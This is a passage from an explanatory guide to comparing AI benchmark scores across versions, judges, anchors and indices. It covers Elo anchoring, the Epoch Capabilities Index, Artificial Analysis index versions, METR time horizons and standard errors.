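Links also weaken over time. If a benchmark replaces a sixth of its items each month, as LiveBench plans, the first and seventh versions may share no items, and the maintainer has to link them through the five versions in between. If the six links have independent errors, each with a standard error of 1 point, the combined standard error is about 2.4 points.

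Correcting every score by the average difference between versions can mislead, as it can after a change of judge. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, it removed saturated and public questions, corrected others and added new ones. Models scored 2 points lower on average, but the median difference was only 0.6, so a few models must have fallen much further than the rest. Adding 2 points to every new score would overcorrect most of them.

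Exams for people have used links like these for decades. The SAT, a US college entrance exam, has new questions every year but keeps its scores comparable. The blogger datamager used the same approach to put the best AI models since early 2023 on one scale. The top score rose by nearly 1,900 points in three and a half years, but that number means little by itself because whoever builds such a scale chooses the size of a point.

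### Why ratings move when a model joins

Ratings from pairwise comparisons can change when a new model joins, even if the items, the answers and the judge stay the same. Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 comparisons, which puts A 100 Elo points ahead. Model C then joins and wins exactly half of 100 comparisons against each of them. C's results suggest that A and B are equally strong, so fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all 300 comparisons reduces A's lead over B to 65 points.

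| | Before C joins | After, with B fixed at 1000 | After, with A fixed at 1100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1065 | 1100 |
| B | 1000 | 1000 | 1035 |
| C | – | 1033 | 1067 |

An anchor stops the whole scale from drifting up or down and determines which model's published number stays the same. But the gap still shrinks by 35 points, whichever model the maintainer fixes.

Maintainers can freeze A at 1100 and B at 1000 and add C at 1033. The table then implies that A beats C about 60% of the time, when A actually wins half. Freezing keeps old ratings stable but makes the table less accurate, and the inconsistency grows as more models are added.

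Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes combining both approaches for AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. Artificial Analysis fixes the rating of GPT-5.5 (medium effort) at 1000. When a model joins the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis freezes the model's rating for the index and converts it with the formula (rating − 500)/2000. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1812 becomes 0.656, and GPT-5.5's 1000 becomes 0.25.

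A change of statistical method can change the ratings even when the anchor stays fixed. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis began fitting AA-Briefcase ratings with a statistical model that accounts for differences in how reliable the judgments are. The anchor stayed at 1000 and the order of the AI models was largely the same, but the ratings shifted.

A new anchor can also change what a rating means. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) set human experts to 1000 on GDPval-AA, its test of professional work, so a rating of 1600 meant 600 points above the experts. The current version fixes an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600, so readers can no longer tell from the anchor alone how a model compares with people.

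After an anchor model is withdrawn, a judge can still compare the anchor's stored answers with those of new models, but the anchor can't answer new questions. Once maintainers have replaced most of the questions, they need a new anchor, and they should run it alongside the old one while both are available. The same applies to a reference model.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses shared models to link dozens of benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method, which it calls "stitching." If some models have been run on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their results show how much harder the second is. Models run on only one of them can then be placed on the same scale.

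Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which uses the Rasch curve with one addition, a slope for each benchmark that determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4) illustrate the slope's effect: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
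| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A model that scores 59% on WeirdML should score about 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI separates models well when their ability is close to its difficulty, but it saturates quickly. WeirdML separates models less sharply, but over a wider range of ability.

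The ECI needs two anchors, where an Elo scale needs one, because benchmark scores alone don't determine its scale. Doubling every gap between capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These two models therefore have no uncertainty on the published scale, and every other model's 90% interval describes its position relative to them.

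Because Epoch AI fits all the data together, a model's ECI can change without any new results for that model. Suppose the unscaled capabilities are 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3 for GPT-5 and 4 for model X. The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so each unit of capability equals 10 points and X has an ECI of 160. If new benchmarks then raise GPT-5's unscaled capability to 3.5, each unit equals only 8 points, and X drops to 154 although its own capability is still 4.

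Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The scores come from Epoch's own tests, external leaderboards and developers' reports. Epoch excludes models released before 2023 because there is too little data on them. To be included, a model must also have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustments for random guessing and known errors in the answers.

These adjustments can be large. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the questions in the main part of the first version of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The highest achievable score was 57%, so a score of 40% counts as about 70%. The corrected version enters the index as a separate benchmark with its own difficulty. If a model has taken both versions, Epoch AI uses only the newer score, so it links the versions through other benchmarks rather than by comparing the same model's scores on both.

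### How well the index works

The ECI ranks models in much the same order as other measures. Zhu built a separate scale and found a rank correlation of 0.930 with the ECI across 504 models. Some agreement was inevitable because the two scales share many of the same public scores. Zhu's scale had a weaker rank correlation, 0.700, with human preferences on LMArena, which covered only 69 of the models.

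*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of AI evaluations in academic papers, used the ECI to measure how far the tested models were behind the best available. Its two main results kept the same sign when it used Arena ratings or the Artificial Analysis index instead, although the Artificial Analysis index covered only 55% of the 18,574 papers. This supports the direction of the results but is weak evidence of their size, since a model that is behind on one scale will be behind on any other scale that ranks the models in the same order.

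The assumption that one number can describe a model is harder to defend. Epoch AI also publishes indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a model can do better in one field than its general ECI suggests. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and needed three factors to explain most of the differences: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and harm that depends on context. If maintainers put those benchmarks on one scale, a model's position would depend on which of the three factors the available tests measured.

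Problems with the underlying benchmark scores also affect the index. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only flattering results, and uses its own tests and independent leaderboards to reduce that bias. It also notes that developers can optimize models for particular benchmarks. Some evidence suggests that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case the ECI understates the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* adds that estimates can vary with how models are tested. The index uses each model's best score across settings, so a model tested at more settings has more chances to get a high score.

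*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change that gives the index better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. These comparisons help because two models' overlapping intervals don't show how likely one model is to be better than the other.

Claims about the speed of progress depend most on the scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, while METR's time horizons showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024. The two measures aren't fully independent, because the ECI now includes METR's results among its benchmarks.

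### The Artificial Analysis Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched Progress Index v1 on October 27, 2026, together with version 5 of the Intelligence Index. The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of current tests, and its makers revise it to keep it difficult and relevant. The Progress Index uses item response theory to place models released years apart on one scale that Artificial Analysis says "stays consistent over time."

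The change to version 5 shows why an average can't serve both purposes. After the revision, the leading open-weight model went from 3 points behind the best model overall to 12. The new tests were harder for open-weight models, so a chart that joined the two versions would show a sudden decline even though no model had become worse.

Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now uses the Progress Index to chart progress over time, by country, and for open and proprietary models. It also uses the index as a threshold when tracking the cost of a given level of capability. As with the ECI, new evidence can change the index's estimates of old models even when the method stays the same, so anyone citing a score should record the date as well as the version.

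### METR's revised task set

METR measures agents by their time horizon, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. Task length is measured by how long human experts take, and a curve relates that length to a model's success rate. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%. The unit is human working time, which doesn't depend on any other model, but scores from different versions may still need linking.

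In its January 2026 revision, METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15. It also changed the descriptions or human times of 53 others, which left 102 unchanged. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
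|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

All seven models kept their order, but the gaps between them changed greatly. GPT-5's horizon used to be 16 times as long as the later GPT-4's and is now 59 times as long, an increase from four doublings to almost six.

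The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, which raises the implied yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, called the faster estimate the update's most relevant news for people who follow AI. But part of the change comes from lower scores for old models, and METR believes the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR also fitted the trend to somewhat different sets of models in the two versions.

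To estimate the doubling time since 2019, METR combined the new horizons with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The result was 196 days, the same as before, but reusing the old horizons makes this agreement weaker evidence of stability. The new tasks lowered both GPT-4 estimates by more than a third, and they might have lowered GPT-3.5's as well, which would have made growth look faster.

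METR had also moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It ran a bridge study to separate the effect of the new software from that of the new tasks. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes with Inspect, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes, but success rates differed significantly only for GPT-4o and o3. On the new tasks, the three models METR tested had nearly identical results with both systems. METR concluded that the software explained only a small part of the revision.

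The revision made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. However, few tasks are too hard for the latest models, so their horizons are sensitive to how the results are analyzed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less, which changed the distances between models even though the tasks stayed the same.

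Converting another benchmark's overall score to a time horizon requires a further assumption. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) assumed a typical slope of 0.6 when results for individual tasks were unavailable. Suppose every task takes people an hour. A model that scores 50% has a horizon of one hour whatever the slope. A model that scores 70% has a horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes with a slope of 0.6, but 4 hours 20 minutes with a slope of 0.4. The uncertainty grows with distance from the data, as it does with the link through models A and B.

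METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps both versions available, so readers can check which one a claim is based on. The more basic problem is that nobody has precisely defined which population of tasks the set represents. METR (2026) warns that reasonable choices could therefore lead to quite different trends.

### How six benchmarks changed a price index

Zhu's study of AI prices, described in the section on costs, shows most clearly that linking scores can preserve the order of models without preserving the distances between them. To compare prices at constant quality, Zhu needed one capability scale for models tested on different benchmarks. The scale uses 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks.

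Ten benchmarks link the older models to the newer ones. Each has at least ten scores on each side of July 1, 2024 and still distinguishes between recent models. Zhu first estimated the difficulty and slope of these ten, then held those estimates fixed while fitting everything else. This prevents a new benchmark with few results from distorting the link, but a defect in any of the ten affects the whole scale.

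Zhu then audited the ten linking benchmarks for signs of contamination. Zhu planned to compare models released before and after each benchmark appeared, but seven of the benchmarks were older than nearly every model. Zhu also tested whether each benchmark was unexpectedly easy or hard for models from particular years. This test flagged six of the nine benchmarks it could be used on. Contamination could cause this pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years. Developers had themselves reported 40% of the scores on the linking benchmarks, compared with 19% on the others.

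When Zhu removed the six flagged benchmarks and fitted the scale again, the order of the models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998. The price index changed much more. Zhu gives the result for three ways of handling errors in the capability estimates:

| Treatment of error | Annual price fall, all ten benchmarks | Annual price fall, without the six | Slowdown in log points |
|---|---|---|---|
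| Ignore it | 59% | 32% | 0.51 |
| Correct each estimate for its uncertainty | 53% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Zhu's planned method | 40% | 29% | 0.17 |

With the planned method, the interval for the slowdown runs from −0.32 to 0.67, so the slowdown could be zero. Zhu argues that this method weakens the estimated relationship between price and capability, which hides part of the effect. The evidence for a large shift therefore depends on the other two methods, and Zhu doesn't know which of the three is correct.

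The index changed because it depends on how much more buyers pay for a more capable model. With all ten benchmarks and no correction for error, a model one unit higher on the scale typically costs 2.7 times as much. If a new model offers that extra unit at the old price, the price of constant quality falls by 63%. Without the six benchmarks, a model one unit higher typically costs only 1.6 times as much, so the same improvement counts as a 38% fall. The average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 units on both scales.

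The audit can't establish that the six benchmarks were contaminated, or that the other four were clean. It also found that old models have the least certain positions. The median standard error was 0.197 for models released in 2024 and 0.097 for those released in 2026, largely because evaluators had tested the older models on fewer benchmarks. Nobody can run the missing tests on models that their providers have withdrawn.

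### Stable order and stable distance

Suppose the best models of four successive years score 100, 110, 120 and 130 on one scale, and 100, 105, 115 and 130 on another. The models are in the same order on both scales, so the rank correlation is 1. But progress is steady at 10 points a year on the first scale, while on the second it speeds up from 5 points a year to 15. We therefore can't use rank correlation to determine whether progress was steady or sped up.

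Some claims depend only on the order of the models, such as which model is best, or which is the cheapest above a fixed threshold, provided the model that sets the threshold keeps its place in the ranking. Claims that progress has accelerated, that open models are catching up or that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by 40% depend on the distances between scores. A maintainer can't support these with a rank correlation, because it measures only whether the order is preserved.

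A better test is to repeat the link without some of the models, items or benchmarks that support it, and then recalculate the published result. With five link models, a maintainer can leave out each one in turn and convert C's score five times. If the results range from 68 to 74, the maintainer can report that range, but it would not support a claim that C beats an old score of 72. Zhu similarly recommends that anyone who publishes a quality-adjusted price index test the spacing of the capability scale and show how the result varies with the treatment of error.

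## Checking whether two published scores can be compared

Two published scores that look comparable may come from different questions, judges or settings. A reader can check for this in six steps before drawing a conclusion from the difference between them.

### Six checks for a reader

| Check | If the two scores differ on it | If nobody states it |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Look for scores of both models under one version | Compare only scores from the same table on the same day |
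| Items | Compare results on the shared items, or use a published link | Treat the gap as unknown, even if the benchmark's name is the same |
| Judge | Look for a bridge study or a full regrade | Ignore gaps of a few points |
| Harness and effort | Conclude only that one model and setup beat another | Allow for a developer having chosen a favorable setup |
| Anchor | Compare each model's distance from a model in both tables | Use the order within each table and ignore the ratings |
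| Uncertainty | Combine the two errors, as shown below | Estimate the error from the number of items |

A failed check matters less when the gap between the two scores is large. On the SWE-bench leaderboard, the median spread between a model's scores in different harnesses was 15.6 points. A 30-point lead would probably remain after a change of harness, but a 5-point lead wouldn't show which model is better.

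Two scores can also fail several checks even if they share a benchmark's name and all its questions. Surge AI's GDP.pdf benchmark tests reasoning over long professional documents. Artificial Analysis runs the same 100 tasks but gives models extracted text and page images instead of the original PDF, and uses a different judge. It therefore warns that its scores aren't directly comparable with Surge AI's.

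A published score may be an estimate rather than a measurement. Raschka (2026) notes that Artificial Analysis' model pages can show an estimated total while the firm's own evaluation is pending.

### Nine versions of one index in eleven months

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is good for practicing these checks because the firm changes it often and publishes a detailed history. The index is a weighted average of about ten tests. Nine versions appeared between January and November 2026, and Artificial Analysis has since labeled the index v5.0.2.

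| Version | Start (2026) | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt in place of MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench |
| 4.1 | June 16 | Harder agent tasks, a new version of GDPval-AA, no more IFBench |
| 4.1.1 | August 6 | A new grader for three tests, corrected grading for a fourth |
| 4.2 | September 4 | AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf in, GPQA Diamond out |
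| 4.3 | September | Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA in place of older agent tests |
| 4.3.1 | September | New judges for pairwise comparisons |
| 4.3.2 | September | A new anchor for GDPval-AA, a new rating formula for both pairwise tests |
| 5.0 | October 27 | Four new or replacement tests with half of the total weight |
| 5.0.1 | November | Corrected grading for CritPt, with a regrade of all models |

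When Artificial Analysis released v4.0 of its index, the top score fell from 73 to 50. According to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*, GPT-5.2 led with 50, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro with 48. The top score fell because the tests had become harder. Artificial Analysis had removed three tests that the leaders had nearly mastered, and the best score on CritPt, a new physics test, was only 11.5%, as VentureBeat reported. If a test counts for 10% of an index, replacing a score of 90% with one of 11.5% lowers the total by almost 8 points. An older model with a score of 60 from the previous version would have appeared ten points better than GPT-5.2.

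Artificial Analysis made some changes without changing the version number. While v4.0 was current, it replaced the graders of AA-Omniscience and GDPval-AA because their provider had deprecated the old ones, and it updated the GDPval-AA ratings used in the index. The DeepLearning.AI article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports a score of 51 for GPT-5.2 on v4.0, one point above its launch score. A revision or rounding could explain the difference, so a reader needs the date as well as the version.

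Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows what v4.1 did to a single model. It had 54 points in April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026), and 43 in June, when Artificial Analysis (2026) announced v4.1. Other models also have scores from more than one version:

| Model | Earlier score | Later score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 (v4.0) | 43 (v4.1) | −11 |
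| Claude Fable 5 | 60 (v4.1) | 50 (v4.3) | −10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 (v4.1.1) | 51 (v4.3) | −12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 (v4.3.2) | 46 (v5.0) | −9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 (v4.3) | 57 (v5.0) | +4 |

No single correction would fit all of these changes. A chart that ignored the versions would also hide progress, because the top score was 57 in April, 53 at the launch of v4.3 and 58 at the launch of v5.0. New models were much better, but the tests became harder at about the same rate.

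Kimi K2.6's 11-point fall has several possible causes, since v4.1 changed the tasks, the weights and the judging at the same time. GDPval-AA went from one judge to a panel of three, and the limit on an agent's turns rose from 100 to 250. Readers can't tell from the published totals how much each change contributed.

### What the new grader of v4.1.1 changed

In three of the index's tests, a model checks short answers against an answer key. These tests are Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions; AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long texts; and AA-Omniscience. Until August, three different models graded them, including GPT-4o. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced all three graders with GPT-5.6 Luna, chosen for its strong agreement with human judgment.

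The update changed most models' scores by less than a point. The largest increase was 2.7 points, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. A reader who has one score from each version can compare the gap between them with that figure. If the model with the newer score leads by 2 points, the update alone might explain the lead, but a 5-point lead is larger than any known gain from the update.

A small change in the total can come from a large change in one test. The three regraded tests made up 30% of the index, so if they accounted for all of Muse Spark's gain, its average score on them rose by 9 points. The same update also corrected the grading of τ³-Banking, a customer service test that made up 14% of the index. If that test alone accounted for the gain, the model's score on it rose by 19 points. Artificial Analysis could have separated the effects of the two changes by applying them one at a time.

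### Four versions in September

Artificial Analysis (2026) said in September that it had held back updates to keep its index stable through several major model launches. This made those models easier to compare, but it also kept GPQA Diamond in the index after the leading models had saturated it. With v4.2, Artificial Analysis began releasing parts of its planned v5 early, and three more versions followed within the month.

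Artificial Analysis described v4.3 as a change to harder agent tasks, but it also changed the Terminal-Bench harness. Terminal-Bench went from 89 tasks run in Terminus 2 to 66 tasks run in mini-swe-agent. A model's old and new Terminal-Bench scores therefore fail the checks for both items and harness.

Version 4.3.1 changed the judges of all pairwise comparisons to Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The two tests that use such comparisons, GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, made up a quarter of the index at the time. Version 4.3.2 then changed the anchor of GDPval-AA and the rating formula of both tests. The version history doesn't record how much either update affected the index.

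Even a change in the last digit of a version number can affect whether two scores are comparable. NAAIMES recommends reserving that digit for bug fixes, but Artificial Analysis has used it for new judges and a new anchor. Readers should therefore check what changed, even between v4.3.1 and v4.3.2.

### How GDPval-AA turns matches into ratings

GDPval-AA tests agents on 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a presentation. Each agent runs in Stirrup, Artificial Analysis' own harness, and submits files. A judge compares two models' files for the same task without knowing which models produced them.

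Artificial Analysis chooses the pairs in two stages. First, it spreads each model's comparisons evenly over tasks, judges and opponents to get rough ratings. It then mainly pairs models with similar ratings, since close matches give the most information per comparison. Throughout, it keeps each model's comparisons balanced across the tasks so that a few favorable tasks don't determine its rating.

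Artificial Analysis draws one judge from the panel of three to decide each match, which costs about a third as much as asking all three. Over many matches, the rating reflects a mix of the three judges' preferences, but the choice of judge adds some noise to each verdict. Tasks with audio or video always go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the panel offers no protection from that judge's biases on those tasks.

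The current version fits the ratings with Crowd-BT, an extension of the Bradley-Terry model for judges that make mistakes. If *p* is the chance that A wins under the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that the judge picks A is

$$P(\text{judge picks A}) = \eta\,p + (1 - \eta)(1 - p)$$

Here η is the quality of the judging. At η = 1 the formula is the ordinary one, and at η = 0.5 the verdict is a coin toss. Suppose A is 200 points stronger than B, so *p* is 76%, and η is 0.9. The judge picks A only 71% of the time. The ordinary formula would turn that win rate into a gap of 154 points, while Crowd-BT recovers the 200. Switching to Crowd-BT can therefore widen the gaps between models even if every verdict stays the same.

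Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a rating of 1600 in July, when the scale was still anchored to human experts. The current anchor, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also has a rating of 1600, but this doesn't show that the two models are equally good, because the anchor changed between the two ratings.

Ratings also changed within a single version of GDPval-AA. Between June 16 and July 17, Claude Fable 5 fell from 1818 to 1760 on v2, Opus 4.8 from 1638 to 1600 and GPT-5.5 from 1531 to 1494. New models had joined, which can shift older ratings, though different effort settings may also have contributed. Kimi K3 entered in July at 1668, which is 68 points above Opus 4.8's July rating but 30 above its June rating.

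### Ratings frozen at entry in AA-Briefcase

AA-Briefcase, the other pairwise test, has 91 tasks in four simulated business projects, each lasting several weeks and involving thousands of files. Judges use a rubric to check whether the work meets specific requirements, and they compare pairs of submissions to decide which has the better analysis or presentation. Artificial Analysis converts the rubric results into simulated matches, then combines them with the pairwise comparisons into one rating.

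The same judge always grades a given rubric check, so a judge that is strict about a requirement is equally strict with every model. Differences in strictness between judges therefore can't favor one model over another. The assignment of judges can still favor a model if the judge for a check gives that model's style higher scores.

When a model enters the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis freezes the AA-Briefcase rating used in the index. The model's rating on the AA-Briefcase leaderboard can keep changing. Raschka warns that an index total recalculated from current ratings may therefore differ from the official one.

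Freezing can reverse the order of two models. Suppose model X enters at 1700 and later drifts down to 1640, and model Y then enters at 1650.

| | Current rating | Frozen rating | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1640 | 1700 | 9.0 points |
| Model Y | 1650 | 1650 | 8.6 points |

Y is ahead on the current leaderboard, but X gets 0.4 points more in the index. The effect is small because AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15% and the conversion formula spreads the full range over 2,000 rating points. It matters only for models that are nearly tied. The advantage is that a model's index score doesn't change every time a competitor is added.

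### Why the open-weight gap grew from 3 points to 12

Artificial Analysis reported a 12-point gap on v5 between Claude Opus 5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, up from 3 points on v4.3. Moonshot AI had introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23.

Kimi's score fell from 55 on v4.3.2, recorded in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, to 46 on v5. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 on both, if we take its earlier score from Schock's (2026) *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*. The gap between them therefore grew from 3 points to 12. Because the models are the same and the scores are only days apart, the change must come almost entirely from the index.

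Published results for the four new or replacement tests show where the v5 gap comes from. Artificial Analysis doesn't give a FrontierCode score for Kimi in its announcement, but the best open-weight model scored 28% on that test, so Kimi, which is open-weight, can't have scored higher.

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
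| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 28% or less | 2.7 points or more |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |
| The other five tests | 50% | – | – | Less than 1 point |
| Whole index | 100% | 58 | 46 | 12 points |

The other five tests were already in v4.3.2, although Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience's questions and halved the weight of GDP.pdf. If the two models' results on these five tests stayed about the same, the tests also contributed less than 1 point to the old gap. The half of the index that Artificial Analysis replaced must then have contributed about 2 points, while its replacement contributes about 11. That would mean Kimi trailed by an average of about 4 points on the removed tests and 22 on the new ones.

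The new test mix therefore explains essentially all of the 9-point increase. Rounding could hide a small remaining change, since each gap between whole-number scores can be off by up to a point. But there is no evidence here that open-weight models lost ground in October.

It is harder to say which gap is the better measure. The results fit a model that is strong at general terminal work and weaker at science and academic knowledge, which count for more in v5. When v5 launched, Kimi had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 67%, but it trails most on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science. Tests with private questions or answers also rose from 45% of the weight to 60%, which may have removed an advantage Kimi had on public questions. That can't be the main reason the gaps differ, though, because HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science are both public.

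The size of the gap also depends on the choice of questions, and harder questions tend to widen it. CritPt v2 has 70 problems, but the index uses only 40, because seven leading models had solved the other 30 in all five attempts. Kimi is 16 points behind Opus 5.5 on the 40 hard problems. If both models solved all of the other 30, the gap on the full set would be only 9 points.

The order of the models also changed. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported two days before v5 that Kimi had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the index. On v5, Astra was 11 points ahead of Kimi. A news story from that week can mislead someone who compares it with the current table, even if it was accurate about v4.3.2.

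Even the label "open-weight" needs a date, because a model's status can change. Moonshot AI had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights when v5 appeared. The best score among models with released weights was 32, which would make the gap 26 points. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page now offers the model for download.

In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index. It also described the gap between open and closed models as narrowing, based on the Progress Index, which links models from different years. These statements don't conflict, because the first compares models at one time on one set of tests, while the second concerns how long an open model took to match an earlier closed one.

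### Effort settings and published costs

Effort settings can matter more than the choice of model. On v5, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, a difference of 23 points. Kimi scores 46, so Opus is 12 points ahead of it at maximum effort and would be 11 points behind at low effort. The gap between low and maximum effort also depends on the version. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it was 10 points on v4.3 and is 20 on v5.

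Maximum effort also raises the cost of Opus 5.5 from 98 cents to $10.04 per task. A buyer who won't pay for that should look for the score at the setting they would use.

Costs need the same checks as scores. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort cost $3.26 per task on v4.3 and $6.24 on v5, probably because the newer tasks take more work. Reports from January instead give the total cost of running the index, which was $2,322 for GPT-5.2. When Artificial Analysis added costs per task in June, it also began counting discounts for cached input.

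Published costs may also leave out the judge. For GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis counts only the contestant's own calls, not judging or document preparation. The judge checks each of 1,275 criteria in a separate call, and every model attempts the tasks five times, which makes 6,375 judge calls per contestant. At 0.9 cents each, the price of a pointwise call in the worked example, judging would add about $57 per contestant to the published cost.

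### The error on a 500-item score

Suppose two scores pass the first five checks, so that only chance remains. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 60% on 500 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points. The 95% interval, about two standard errors on each side, runs from 56% to 64%. It describes how much the score might differ on another 500 questions of the same kind.

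The standard error of the difference between two scores depends on whether the models answered the same questions. Suppose model A scores 64% and model B scores 60%, each on a different set of 500 questions. Their standard errors are 2.1 and 2.2 points, which combine to √(2.1² + 2.2²), or about 3.1 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about 6 points either side of the 4-point lead, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

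If both answered the same 500 questions, a hard set lowers both scores, and only the questions on which they differ matter. Let *b* be the share that only A got right and *c* the share that only B got right:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{n}}$$

If *b* is 12% and *c* is 8%, the standard error is 2.0 points, and the 4-point lead is now just large enough to distinguish from chance. A reader needs the results for each question to calculate this, which is a good reason for maintainers to publish them, or at least *b* and *c* if the questions are private.

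An interval may cover only some sources of error. For v4.0, Artificial Analysis estimated a 95% interval of less than ±1 point, based on more than ten repeated runs of some models. If both scores have an error of ±1, their difference has an error of ±1.4. GPT-5.2's lead of 1 point over Claude Opus 4.5 was therefore within the variation between repeated runs.

Repeated runs use the same questions, so they can't measure the error from the choice of questions, which may be larger. The four coding and science tests in v5 have 40 to 132 tasks each and make up half of the index. If a model passes about half of the tasks, these tests alone give the total a standard error of up to 1.5 points, or a 95% range of up to about 3 points either way. The error in the difference between two models on the same version is usually smaller than these figures imply, because both models attempt the same tasks.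 Even so, Opus 5.5's 1-point lead over GPT-6 Astra on v5 is weak evidence that it would also lead on a new set of similar tasks.

### How often a higher average means a better model

A lead can be larger than chance would explain and still come from a single task. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, by YongKyung Oh, examined this on ten public leaderboards. Oh compared every pair among the top 20 models, or among 14 where the data were more limited, and checked whether the model with the better average also passed three tests.

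1. Its average lead is more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead across tasks.
2. It wins on more than 60% of the tasks.
3. Reversing the order would require removing more than 20% of the tasks.

Oh calls a comparison fragile if it fails any of the three tests. Suppose A beats B by 20 points on one task and loses by 1 point on each of nine others. A's average is 1.1 points higher, but A wins only 10% of the tasks, and removing the task it won reverses the order. Its average lead is only 0.17 times the standard deviation of the score differences across tasks, so the comparison fails all three tests.

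| Leaderboard | What it tests | Tasks or datasets | Fragile pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Academic knowledge | 57 | 39% |
| Open VLM | Understanding images and text | 29 | 42% |
| LiveBench | General language tasks | 21 | 44% |
| Open ASR | Speech recognition | 8 | 46% |
| VBench | Video generation | 16 | 54% |
| TabArena (three boards) | Predictions from tables | 8 to 30 | 58% to 61% |
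| TSFM-Bench (two error measures) | Forecasting | 72 | 62% and 75% |

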